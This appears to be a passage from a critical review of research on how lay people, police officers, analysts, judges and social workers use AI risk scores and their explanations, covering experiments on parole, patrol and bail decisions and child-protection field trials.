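In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw the explanation, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them.

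When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. They treated the text mostly as a reason to agree. A custody officer who receives a fluent paragraph with every risk score might react the same way.

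### Parole decisions with a display of possible bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to make decisions fairer instead of more accurate. They recruited 48 lay people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant made parole decisions alone, with a recommendation from an AI, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The order of these three conditions varied.

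The researchers drew the candidates from ProPublica's Broward County data but copied each criminal record across Black and white men and women, so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending. They added photographs to make the candidates seem real. Half of the candidates had reoffended, and the AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time.

A dashed line on the chart showed how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group, and bars showed how much each input contributed to the bias. The researchers generated the displays from random numbers rather than a real model, and showed high and low bias equally often.

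| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Precision (share of those denied parole who reoffended) | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between ethnic groups (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between the sexes (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| *Gap expected from luck alone (points)* | *27* | *19* | *14* |
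| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The display appeared to work well. Both accuracy gaps fell by more than half compared with unaided decisions, and seven of the ten fairness measures differed significantly between the three conditions after correction for multiple tests. Precision was also significantly higher with the display than in either other condition. Overall accuracy did not change, which is unsurprising because neither the advice nor the display contained information about who would reoffend.

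Daish and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the display improved fairness over the balanced recommendations alone. In the abstract, they write that it "marginally improved" fairness, but in the conclusion they call decisions made with the display "significantly" fairer than those made with unexplained advice. The abstract's wording seems safer, because the significant reductions in bias discussed in the paper are relative to unaided decisions.

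A more serious problem is that participants made 32 decisions with the display but only eight alone. Over eight decisions, an unbiased person with a 60 per cent chance of judging any candidate correctly might get three of the four Black candidates right and two of the four white candidates, a gap of 25 points. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so gaps in opposite directions did not cancel out. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions and 14 points over 32, very close to what they found.

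They report that a simulation they ran before the experiment found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but that result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The gap between the sexes also shrank even though the display never mentioned sex, which again suggests luck. A fairly inexpensive experiment with 32 decisions in every condition would settle the matter.

The gain in precision may have a similar cause. People deciding alone had an average precision of 45 per cent, although more than half of all denials must be right when half the candidates reoffend and 60 per cent of decisions are correct. The average can be lower because someone who denies parole to only one candidate out of eight, and gets that one wrong, has a precision of zero. Such extreme scores are less common over 32 decisions.

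The parole display did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Daish and colleagues note that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice in Bansal's experiment, an effect the parole display did not have. But participants found the display harder to use, and when asked about its charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent.

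A police force could borrow this experiment's idea of warning staff about a tool's bias, but could not use its results to estimate how much fairer their decisions would become. With a real tool, the warning would also have to be true. Because the experiment used random displays, it cannot show whether an officer who knew that a tool tended to overrate Black suspects would correct for it sensibly or too much.

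### Lay samples, low stakes and artificial cases

It is unclear how well these results predict what a judge or a police officer would do. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, which is mildly reassuring, but their studies covered many fields and the professionals they mention are doctors. Judges know things about local courts and defendants that lay people don't, so they may notice when a score makes no sense. But experienced judges may also be too confident to change their minds when the score is right.

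Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Daish's participants earned £11.54 an hour, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to prison. People might read an explanation more carefully if someone's freedom depended on it, but they might also become defensive. No online experiment reproduces the pressure on a judge, who may face public anger for releasing a man who then commits a murder, but usually not for detaining someone needlessly.

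The cases are artificial too. Experimenters often choose them so that the model makes enough errors to study, whereas an officer may see dozens of reasonable scores before a bad one. The typical experiment in the meta-analysis lasted one session of about 30 cases, so it could not show whether, over several months, people learn a tool's weaknesses or stop reading the explanations.

These experiments also measure decision quality, but an explanation may be worth having even if it doesn't change that. None of them asked participants to prove how a false entry on a form had affected the score, as Rodríguez needed to do.

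## Experiments and studies with police officers and crime analysts

Unlike most lay participants, police officers already have views about how robbers escape or which streets need a patrol, and these views may affect how they respond to a model's advice. Researchers have tested far fewer professionals than lay people, and have mostly measured what professionals think of the advice, not whether it improves their decisions.

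### Trust in advice that matches experience

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports the most careful test of AI explanations with working officers. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen recruited 124 Dutch officers through four local police departments and gave them up to three short fictional cases: a burglary near the German border, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case the offenders had fled, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places where the officer could go to intercept them. The Dutch police were developing a real system of this kind.

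The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which position their experience favoured. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape in fast cars by motorway, so of the two positions, the one near the motorway entrance matched professional judgement. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the matching position and whether it gave a one-sentence reason. In the robbery case, the reason for the matching position was that robbers "often flee via the highway", and the reason for the other was that it would stop them from escaping into the next town.

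Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table shows the average for the 294 responses.

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice did not match | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |
| Advice matched | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |

Trust was 0.38 points higher for matching advice (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason raised trust by 0.13 points, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero.

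Selten and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Advice that did not match officers' judgement and came without a reason still scored 4.73 for trust on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint of 4. The mismatch was also fairly mild, since officers rated the matching advice only about one point closer to their own judgement than the non-matching advice on another seven-point scale.

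The experiment also does not show that explanations are useless. The interval for their effect includes values as large as the effect of matching the officer's judgment, and Selten and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might detect a small effect. All of the apparent gain came from advice that did not match the officer's judgment, where an explanation raised trust by 0.25 points and halved the gap between the two kinds of advice. This could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42), but officers most need an explanation when they disagree with the AI.

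Dutch officers would already know most of what the reasons contained, such as that robbers like motorways. Guo and colleagues' work on the value of explanations suggests that explanations help only when they supply information people have not already used. Longer or more surprising reasons might have worked better.

The experiment also had no correct choice between the two places, so nobody can tell whether officers who trusted the AI more made better decisions. A good explanation should lower officers' trust when the recommendation is bad.

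Officers who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, but the link was weak. By the equation in the paper's appendix, an officer whose trust was 4.73 had a 56 per cent chance of following the AI, and one whose trust was 5.26 had a 59 per cent chance. Selten and colleagues do not report how often officers followed matching and mismatching advice, which would be a better measure of behaviour than trust ratings. They also did not include a group of officers who chose without advice, which would have shown how much the AI changed the others' choices.

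The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* describes an experiment planned for July to September 2026 as a master's project at Brunel University. It presents an ambiguous counter-terrorism case with five suspicious facts, each balanced by a possible innocent explanation. Some participants see only the facts, while others also see a simulated AI risk score, its stated accuracy and a suggested action.

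### Confirmation bias and selective adherence

Selten and colleagues interpret officers' greater trust in advice that matches their own judgement as a sign of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. But an unbiased officer would also trust matching advice more. Suppose an officer and an AI each pick the right one of two places 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right 49 times and both are wrong 9 times. They are therefore right in 49 of the 58 cases where they agree, or 84 per cent, while each is right in only half of the cases where they disagree.

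Officers' reliance on their own view is a bias if they give that view more weight than its past accuracy justifies. Testing for this requires cases with known answers, such as old robberies where the police later learned which way the robbers went.

Experiments about teachers provide better evidence on whether people defer to machines in particular. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

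In their second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, is harder to defend than the Dutch officers' trust in advice that matched their own judgment, because the officers could draw on professional experience rather than an ethnic stereotype.

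Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Shortly before, a scandal had broken over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm that produced discriminatory results in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so the officials may never have had the bias. The evidence that officials, as opposed to other people, follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone would suggest.

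### Fuller explanations and the quality of decisions

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried much fuller explanations than a single sentence. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people to decide where to send a patrol. The researchers recruited retired officers because serving ones were reluctant to take part during the debate about the EU's AI Act.

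In each of eight rounds, participants had three minutes to read an officer's notes on the area, pick a hotspot, see the AI's choice and then make a final decision. One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also received an explanation as text, a chart or both. It included the AI's confidence, the main factors and their percentages, a similar past case and the weather. The AI was imaginary, and the researchers wrote its explanations from a template.

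Retired officers who saw text and charts together reported more trust in the AI, an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats, but their decisions were no better. The format did not significantly affect lay people's trust, although they rated charts and the combined format as more useful than no explanation. No format helped either group to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

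The officers' ratings are weak evidence because the 12 officers were split among four formats, about three per format, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The lay participants' results are stronger evidence because each format had 45 people.

The task may have left little for an explanation to improve. Nobody can know where a patrol would have prevented a crime, so the researchers decided in advance which hotspots were correct. They made the AI right in four of the eight rounds and the notes right in five. Exactly one of the two was right in five rounds, but in three of those the researchers had classed the AI and the notes as equally trustworthy, so even a careful participant might have had to guess.

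Retired officers made about four correct choices on average, and lay people made about three. A lay person who ignored the explanations and always followed the AI would have made four.

In written comments, half of the retired officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. One called the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong", an objection that no explanation of a single hotspot could answer. By contrast, 12 lay participants wrote that they accepted the AI's choice when an explanation was hard to follow.

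### Stated doubts and actual reliance

Professionals do not always use AI in the way their written comments about trusting it suggest. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2022 survey of 1,019 Americans who had worked in policing or law. About 29 per cent had police experience, 42 per cent were lawyers or law students, and 3 per cent were judges. The researchers compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from people, but did not test explanations.

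In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of defendants from Broward County and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed this estimate at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the respondent.

Most people stayed close to their first answer, and 79 per cent gave the advice less than half weight, using the measure that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used for apartment prices. But they gave the algorithm's advice about 6 per cent more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 per cent more than the survey's. Respondents with different professional backgrounds did not differ significantly, though the sample had too few judges to compare them with the rest.

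Respondents' comments often contradicted their behaviour. One distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave it slightly more weight than other sources of advice. Another wrote that algorithms were not very reliable about human behaviour, then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A third wrote that algorithms were good but ignored this one completely. An agency that asked these respondents whether they needed explanations would have learned little about how they would use an unexplained score.

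The algorithm's advantage over the judge may come partly from how the researchers described the two. They told respondents that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed the algorithm from thousands of past records, but described the judge only as having more than ten years' experience. If these descriptions contributed, a sentence about a tool's origins can affect how much people rely on it, even when the sentence contains no information about the individual forecast.

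In the second experiment, respondents imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a robbery suspect's home. A facial recognition match persuaded them as much as an eyewitness, and each raised support for the search by about 5 per cent compared with an anonymous informant. All three sources were "75% (probable) sure". Respondents had no way to check that figure, though if it were accurate, a judge might reasonably treat the three sources alike.

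Reliance also depended on the task. In the third experiment, respondents chose a prison sentence for a drug offence with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years, after seeing a recommendation of two years. They stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a prosecutor or probation officer than from an algorithm or a judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a lenient recommendation may be more convincing when it comes from someone people expect to be harsh.

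The American professionals were willing to use an algorithm, but like the Dutch officers, they mostly relied on their own judgement. Neither group needed an explanation before taking advice from software.

Studies of police attitudes have the same limitation, since an officer who approves of a tool may use it badly, and one who dislikes it may still defer to it. Ronald Dempsey and colleagues found mixed views of AI when they interviewed officers in North Carolina, and Elize Herrewijnen and colleagues found mostly favourable ones in another exploratory study. *Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing* (2026), another experiment with fictional cases, also concerns attitudes.

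### How analysts check a tool

Watching people work avoids some of these problems. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency. The analysts look for cases where the same person may have committed more than one sexual offence against strangers. They work with a database of around 37,000 cases and make many comparisons by hand.

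The tool in the study takes one offence and ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. Coloured cells beside each crime show how much each of five factors contributed to its score: similarity in the offender's behaviour, distance between the crimes, time between them, time of day and difference in the victims' ages. The cells are a feature attribution, and stronger colours mean larger contributions. A separate window, the behavioural matrix, lists what the offender did in each crime and uses no AI.

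Woodhams and colleagues tracked the analysts' eyes and mouse clicks in 16 sessions with real cases. The analysts looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the case in other databases, and next most often at distance and similarity of behaviour. The researchers infer that the tool shows analysts what they need for their decisions.

That is possible, but analysts already knew these two factors best, and the factors also contributed most to the scores, so they tended to have the strongest colours. Eye movements cannot show whether someone looked at a cell out of habit, because it was bright, or because they doubted it.

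The clicks are clearer evidence that analysts checked the ranking rather than just accepting it. Analysts opened the behavioural matrix at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, nearly always to compare a single crime with the original offence. But one analyst opened the matrix only once in each of the last two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time. This analyst may have checked the crimes in other databases or stopped checking.

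The tool also had a chart that compared selected crimes on the five factors. During the study, participants pointed out that the chart's data were wrong, and the researchers had to discard all results about it. The error was unplanned, but it provided the best evidence that professionals can catch a tool's mistakes.

The study does not show that the tool or its explanations led to better decisions. Every ranked list contained at least one crime that really was linked to the original offence, but Woodhams and colleagues do not report how often the analysts found it. They also did not give anyone a version without the coloured cells. The analysts rated the tool easy to use but were divided over whether it made them more productive. The research team had helped develop the tool, and the agency partly funded the work.

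### What a human check can catch

Governments and police forces often defend using a fallible model by saying that a person makes the final decision. Whether that person catches the model's errors depends partly on whether they are more prone to automation bias or confirmation bias.

Suppose each of 100 cases has two possible answers, and a model is right in 80 of them while an officer's first view is right in 70. Their mistakes may be unrelated, or may tend to occur in the same cases.

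| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the officer right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

An officer with complete automation bias always follows the model, and so is right 80 times and catches none of the model's 20 errors. An officer with complete confirmation bias follows the model only when it matches the officer's own first view, and so is right 70 times. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, this officer catches 14 of the model's errors but rejects 24 correct recommendations. If their mistakes are mostly the same, the officer catches only five errors.

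A model that learns from arrest records is likely to share officers' mistakes, because the records partly reflect where officers already patrol. Its advice will therefore tend to match their experience, and Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct errors that match their own biased judgement. If a model is designed to be fairer, its advice will conflict with that judgement and officers may ignore it.

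An officer with automation bias needs an explanation that exposes weak recommendations, while an officer with confirmation bias needs one that makes good recommendations more convincing than bad ones. When officer and model are both wrong, the explanation has to make the officer doubt advice that already seems right. This is probably hardest, since people spend less time on advice they agree with, as Spillner and colleagues found.

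The AI Act's rule on human oversight mentions automation bias but not confirmation bias. Training that only taught officers to be more sceptical of the software could make confirmation bias worse. A force could instead ask officers to record their first view, and later check that view, the model's advice and the final decision against what happened. An independent reviewer could also check a random sample of the cases in which officer and model agreed, because nobody involved in those cases has a reason to raise a doubt.

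### Training, workload and organisation

In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue that whether an officer relies on AI appropriately depends not only on explanations but also on characteristics of the person, the task and the organisation, which would include the officer's training and workload. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Dutch experiment about escape routes.

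They add that a good explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. Much of the British analysts' work was cross-checking, but the Dutch officers had only a short description and a map, so they could not look anything up. An explanation that had no effect in the Dutch study might still help an officer with access to the records decide which fact to verify.

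Cross-checking takes time. The British analysts typically spent 75 minutes to two hours on a session about one offence, whereas participants in the Delft experiment had three minutes per hotspot. A custody officer with several suspects waiting is probably closer to the Delft situation. With so little time, a long explanation may do harm if officers accept whatever they cannot follow, as the lay participants did.

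Practice also seems to matter. Although the analysts had attended a workshop on the tool and received written instructions before the study, their ratings of the unchanged tool still rose from session to session. This suggests that ratings from a single session underestimate how comfortable people will become with an explanation, though higher ratings do not show that people make better decisions.

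Even an explanation that reveals a mistake is of little use to officers who have to follow the recommendation. Albert Meijer and colleagues compared predictive policing in Amsterdam and Berlin. Officers in Amsterdam treated the system as a colleague whose advice they could weigh against their own judgement, while officers in Berlin had less freedom to depart from it.

Bruijnes and colleagues propose a model of how these influences combine, but the experiments with police do not show how much each one matters. A police force could test part of the model using old cases with known outcomes. It could give some officers a fuller explanation, others more time and others both, then count how many of the tool's errors each group caught and how many correct recommendations each group rejected.

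## Field trials and case records of judges and officials using risk scores

The studies of police officers and crime analysts measured opinions, habits and choices, but not what happened to anyone afterwards. To measure those outcomes, researchers have to follow real cases. Some have randomly chosen which cases come with a score, and others have compared records from before and after a tool was introduced.

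### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a person may go home on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that tested whether the PSA helped with this decision. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It listed the scores, a recommendation from the county's grid, and the age and criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment of printouts was effectively random.

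In both groups, the judge also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases, using only each person's first arrest during the study. They wanted to know whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the printout, which is difficult to determine.

### The selective labels problem

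If a judge demands cash bail from a man who is not rearrested, bail may have kept him out of trouble, or he might have done the same without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which cases show the outcome needed to evaluate those decisions.

The counts published by Imai and colleagues show where the gap lies.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
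|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| No cash bail, rearrested (false negatives) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No cash bail, not rearrested (correct releases) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail (behaviour without it unknown) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The last row mixes false positives, who would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail, with people who would not have.

Ben-Michael and colleagues score a way of making decisions by its risk:

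risk = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives.

Both shares are out of all cases, whereas ProPublica calculated its error rates for COMPAS separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. The weight *w* is how bad a needless demand for cash is compared with a release that ends in a rearrest. If *w* is 1, the two mistakes count equally and the risk is the share of wrong decisions.

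The difference in risk between the two groups can be calculated, although the risk for either group alone cannot. Because cases were assigned to the groups at random, about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail. The table counts the ones who were released, and the rest are the false positives. If the unknown share is 70 per cent, the false positives are 17.6 per cent of cases without the PSA and 16.9 per cent with it; if it is 60 per cent, they are 7.6 and 6.9 per cent. The unknown share cancels out in the subtraction, so the difference is 0.7 points either way.

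If false negatives and false positives count equally, the judge's error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the printout. False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, which don't sum exactly because of rounding. This also assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, a defendant behaved better out of fear after hearing the judge read the score aloud.

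### Results in Dane County

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for each defendant's record, and found no significant change in wrong decisions, false negatives or false positives. They also found none among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants taken separately.

They call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the counts above gives a wide 95 per cent interval, from a drop of 9 percentage points in wrong decisions to a rise of 5.5. Their adjustments may narrow that range. Even so, the trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

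The judge paid attention to the printouts. Without them, the judge went against what the PSA would have recommended in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. With them, agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The share of people who had to deposit cash hardly changed, so the printouts seem to have affected who got cash bail rather than how many people did. The judge's choices were not noticeably better in the cases where the printouts changed them.

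The tool was never tried without the judge, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even in the best case, following every recommendation would have produced more false positives, meaning needless demands for cash, than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if a false positive is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a rearrest. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

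This partly reflects the design of Dane County's grid, since a more lenient grid could have produced fewer cash bail recommendations from the same scores.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the printout was useful. The best simple policy they found was to show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. That would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

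Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives. It received only the PSA's inputs and is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The results are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. They also come from very few decision-makers. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection discussed below, that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge. A different judge might have used the same printouts much better or much worse.

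The PSA is simple enough that a judge who reads hundreds of printouts can learn that a pending charge and a missed hearing raise the scores, and may start to think that way in cases without a printout. This would make decisions in the two groups of cases, with and without printouts, more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. The researchers assume that a printout in one case did not influence decisions in another, and cite evidence consistent with this, but a slow change in a judge's habits would be hard to detect.

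The PSA's formula is public and its nine inputs were on the printout, so the tool was about as transparent as a risk score gets, but it did not make the judge's decisions detectably better. The transparency may still have helped. The judge received either the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts together, or none of them, so the effect of the facts cannot be separated from that of the scores. Perhaps the scores alone would have made the judge's decisions worse, and the facts prevented that.

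### A larger trial in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests from that trial. Utah's judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

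The Utah judges were much harsher than the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, and also harsher than the PSA recommended. They required cash bail in about 82 per cent of cases without the PSA and about 76 per cent with it. Agreement with the recommendation rose by about six percentage points, almost the same as in Wisconsin, but in Utah this mostly meant releasing more people.

Imai and colleagues do not report any error rates, but the Dane County method works on their published percentages for rearrests over two years.

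| Share of all cases in Utah | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, rearrested (false negatives) | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| No cash bail, not rearrested (correct releases) | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Cash bail | 81.7% | 76.4% |

With the PSA, false negatives (people whom judges released and police then rearrested) rose by 0.8 percentage points, while false positives (people given cash bail who would not have been rearrested) fell by 4.5 points. About five people avoided needless cash bail for each additional false negative. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on only about 250 rearrests, but the PSA reduced the overall share of wrong decisions by more than chance would easily explain. On this measure, the tool helped unless needless cash bail is less than about a fifth as bad as a release followed by a rearrest.

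The measure doesn't account for whether cash bail does any good. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would not be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, those who would be rearrested only if the judge required cash bail, and those who would be rearrested either way. A risk score groups the second type with the fourth, although bail would not prevent the fourth type from being rearrested. It also can't identify the third type, whom bail harms, perhaps because some lose their jobs after a few weeks in jail.

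The researchers could not tell from any single case which type a defendant was, so they had to assume that they had seen everything the judge saw. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing and they obtained the files. They then recalculated the results under many values for the loss from bail, the loss from a crime and the regret a judge should feel over an unnecessary decision. The PSA generally looked better as the loss assigned to cash bail increased. But once they accounted for whether bail prevents crime, it was often unclear whether judges did better with or without the PSA.

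The formula was equally public in both states, so transparency cannot explain why the results differed. The judges' starting points probably explain more. The PSA moved decisions partway toward its recommendations, which left a fairly lenient judge about as accurate as before and made some very strict judges less strict. Utah's judges also had less information, so a summary of the defendant's record could add more. They still demanded cash from roughly seven in ten of the people the PSA recommended releasing.

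### Records from Kentucky and Virginia

Trials of a year or two can be too short to show what happens once a tool becomes routine. Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In a study published in 2018, the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. She found that judges set bail differently at first, but pretrial release rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased somewhat.

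Alex Albright studied how Kentucky's judges responded to individual recommendations. The law made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it. They did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. These overrides may not have changed the overall racial gap in detention, since Stevenson found no effect on that gap once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. But they do show that a score that doesn't use race can still lead to unequal treatment if officials choose when to follow it.

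Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also used the scores less over time, partly because of conflicting aims in sentencing young people, who score high because they reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they continued to do so.

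An explanation of the score would not have resolved that conflict. A judge who learns that a high score is due mostly to the defendant being 19 may have a better reason to set it aside. That is a sensible use of the information if the goals of sentencing include fairness to the young, but an evaluation based only on reoffending would count it as a failure to follow the tool.

These studies use case records rather than randomised trials, so other changes in the courts could explain some of the results. But they cover far more judges than the Dane County trial, and judges in both states came to rely on the tools less.

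### Child protection

The strongest evidence that a score can help comes from child protection, where officials decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a random half of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 showing the predicted chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

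The model was a logistic regression whose inputs were chosen from several hundred candidates, mostly about the family's earlier contact with the agency. It used no information about the new allegation. Workers knew what kinds of facts it used, but not why a particular score was high or low. Under an agreement with the county, the developers do not disclose which inputs are in the final version.

Children whose teams could see the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. An index combining six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046), and admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower (*p* = 0.07). The researchers had specified the six kinds in advance, but not the index, and the main result is barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence is encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

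The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. But children who later came to harm were more likely to be investigated, and healthier children less likely. Judging by the notes of their discussions, workers with the score focused more on family structure and on what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers could concentrate on the new allegation because the score saved them the effort of piecing together the family's past.

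That would also help explain why the Colorado tool could be useful without an explanation of its scores. The workers had information the model lacked, and they knew roughly what it left out. Supervisors interviewed at the end correctly recalled that the score summarised history and did not measure every kind of future risk.

The trial's findings on race are less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared, but the sample included only 170 Black children, in groups as small as 23. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between social groups. The researchers have since traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the corrected estimates are not significant.

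*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors apparently acted on high scores. Fewer later reports are a less direct sign of safety than fewer injuries, partly because children in foster care no longer live with the people callers might have reported.

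The benefits may also fade, as they did in Kentucky. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limit in a large county's computer system that left some cases without a score. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score had modest effects that weakened over time. Rhema Vaithianathan helped develop several of these tools, including the one in Colorado, so she is unlikely to be biased against them.

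### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar tool since 2016 to screen calls to its child welfare hotline. Very high and very low scores trigger a default decision, but supervisors regularly override it, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services. The first version of the tool predicted both removals from home and further calls to the hotline. Officials dropped the prediction of further calls because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse.

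Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs and showing screeners incorrect scores. The fault let researchers study how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases, which would be unethical to set up deliberately. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

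Screeners departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, which looks like appropriate reliance. Someone who ignored the tool would show the same pattern if their own judgement was better than chance, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. The screeners could also look up much of the family's history themselves, which gave them a way to notice that a score did not fit. Many of the errors were mild, though, and the results do not show whether screeners would catch a badly wrong score that matched their suspicions.

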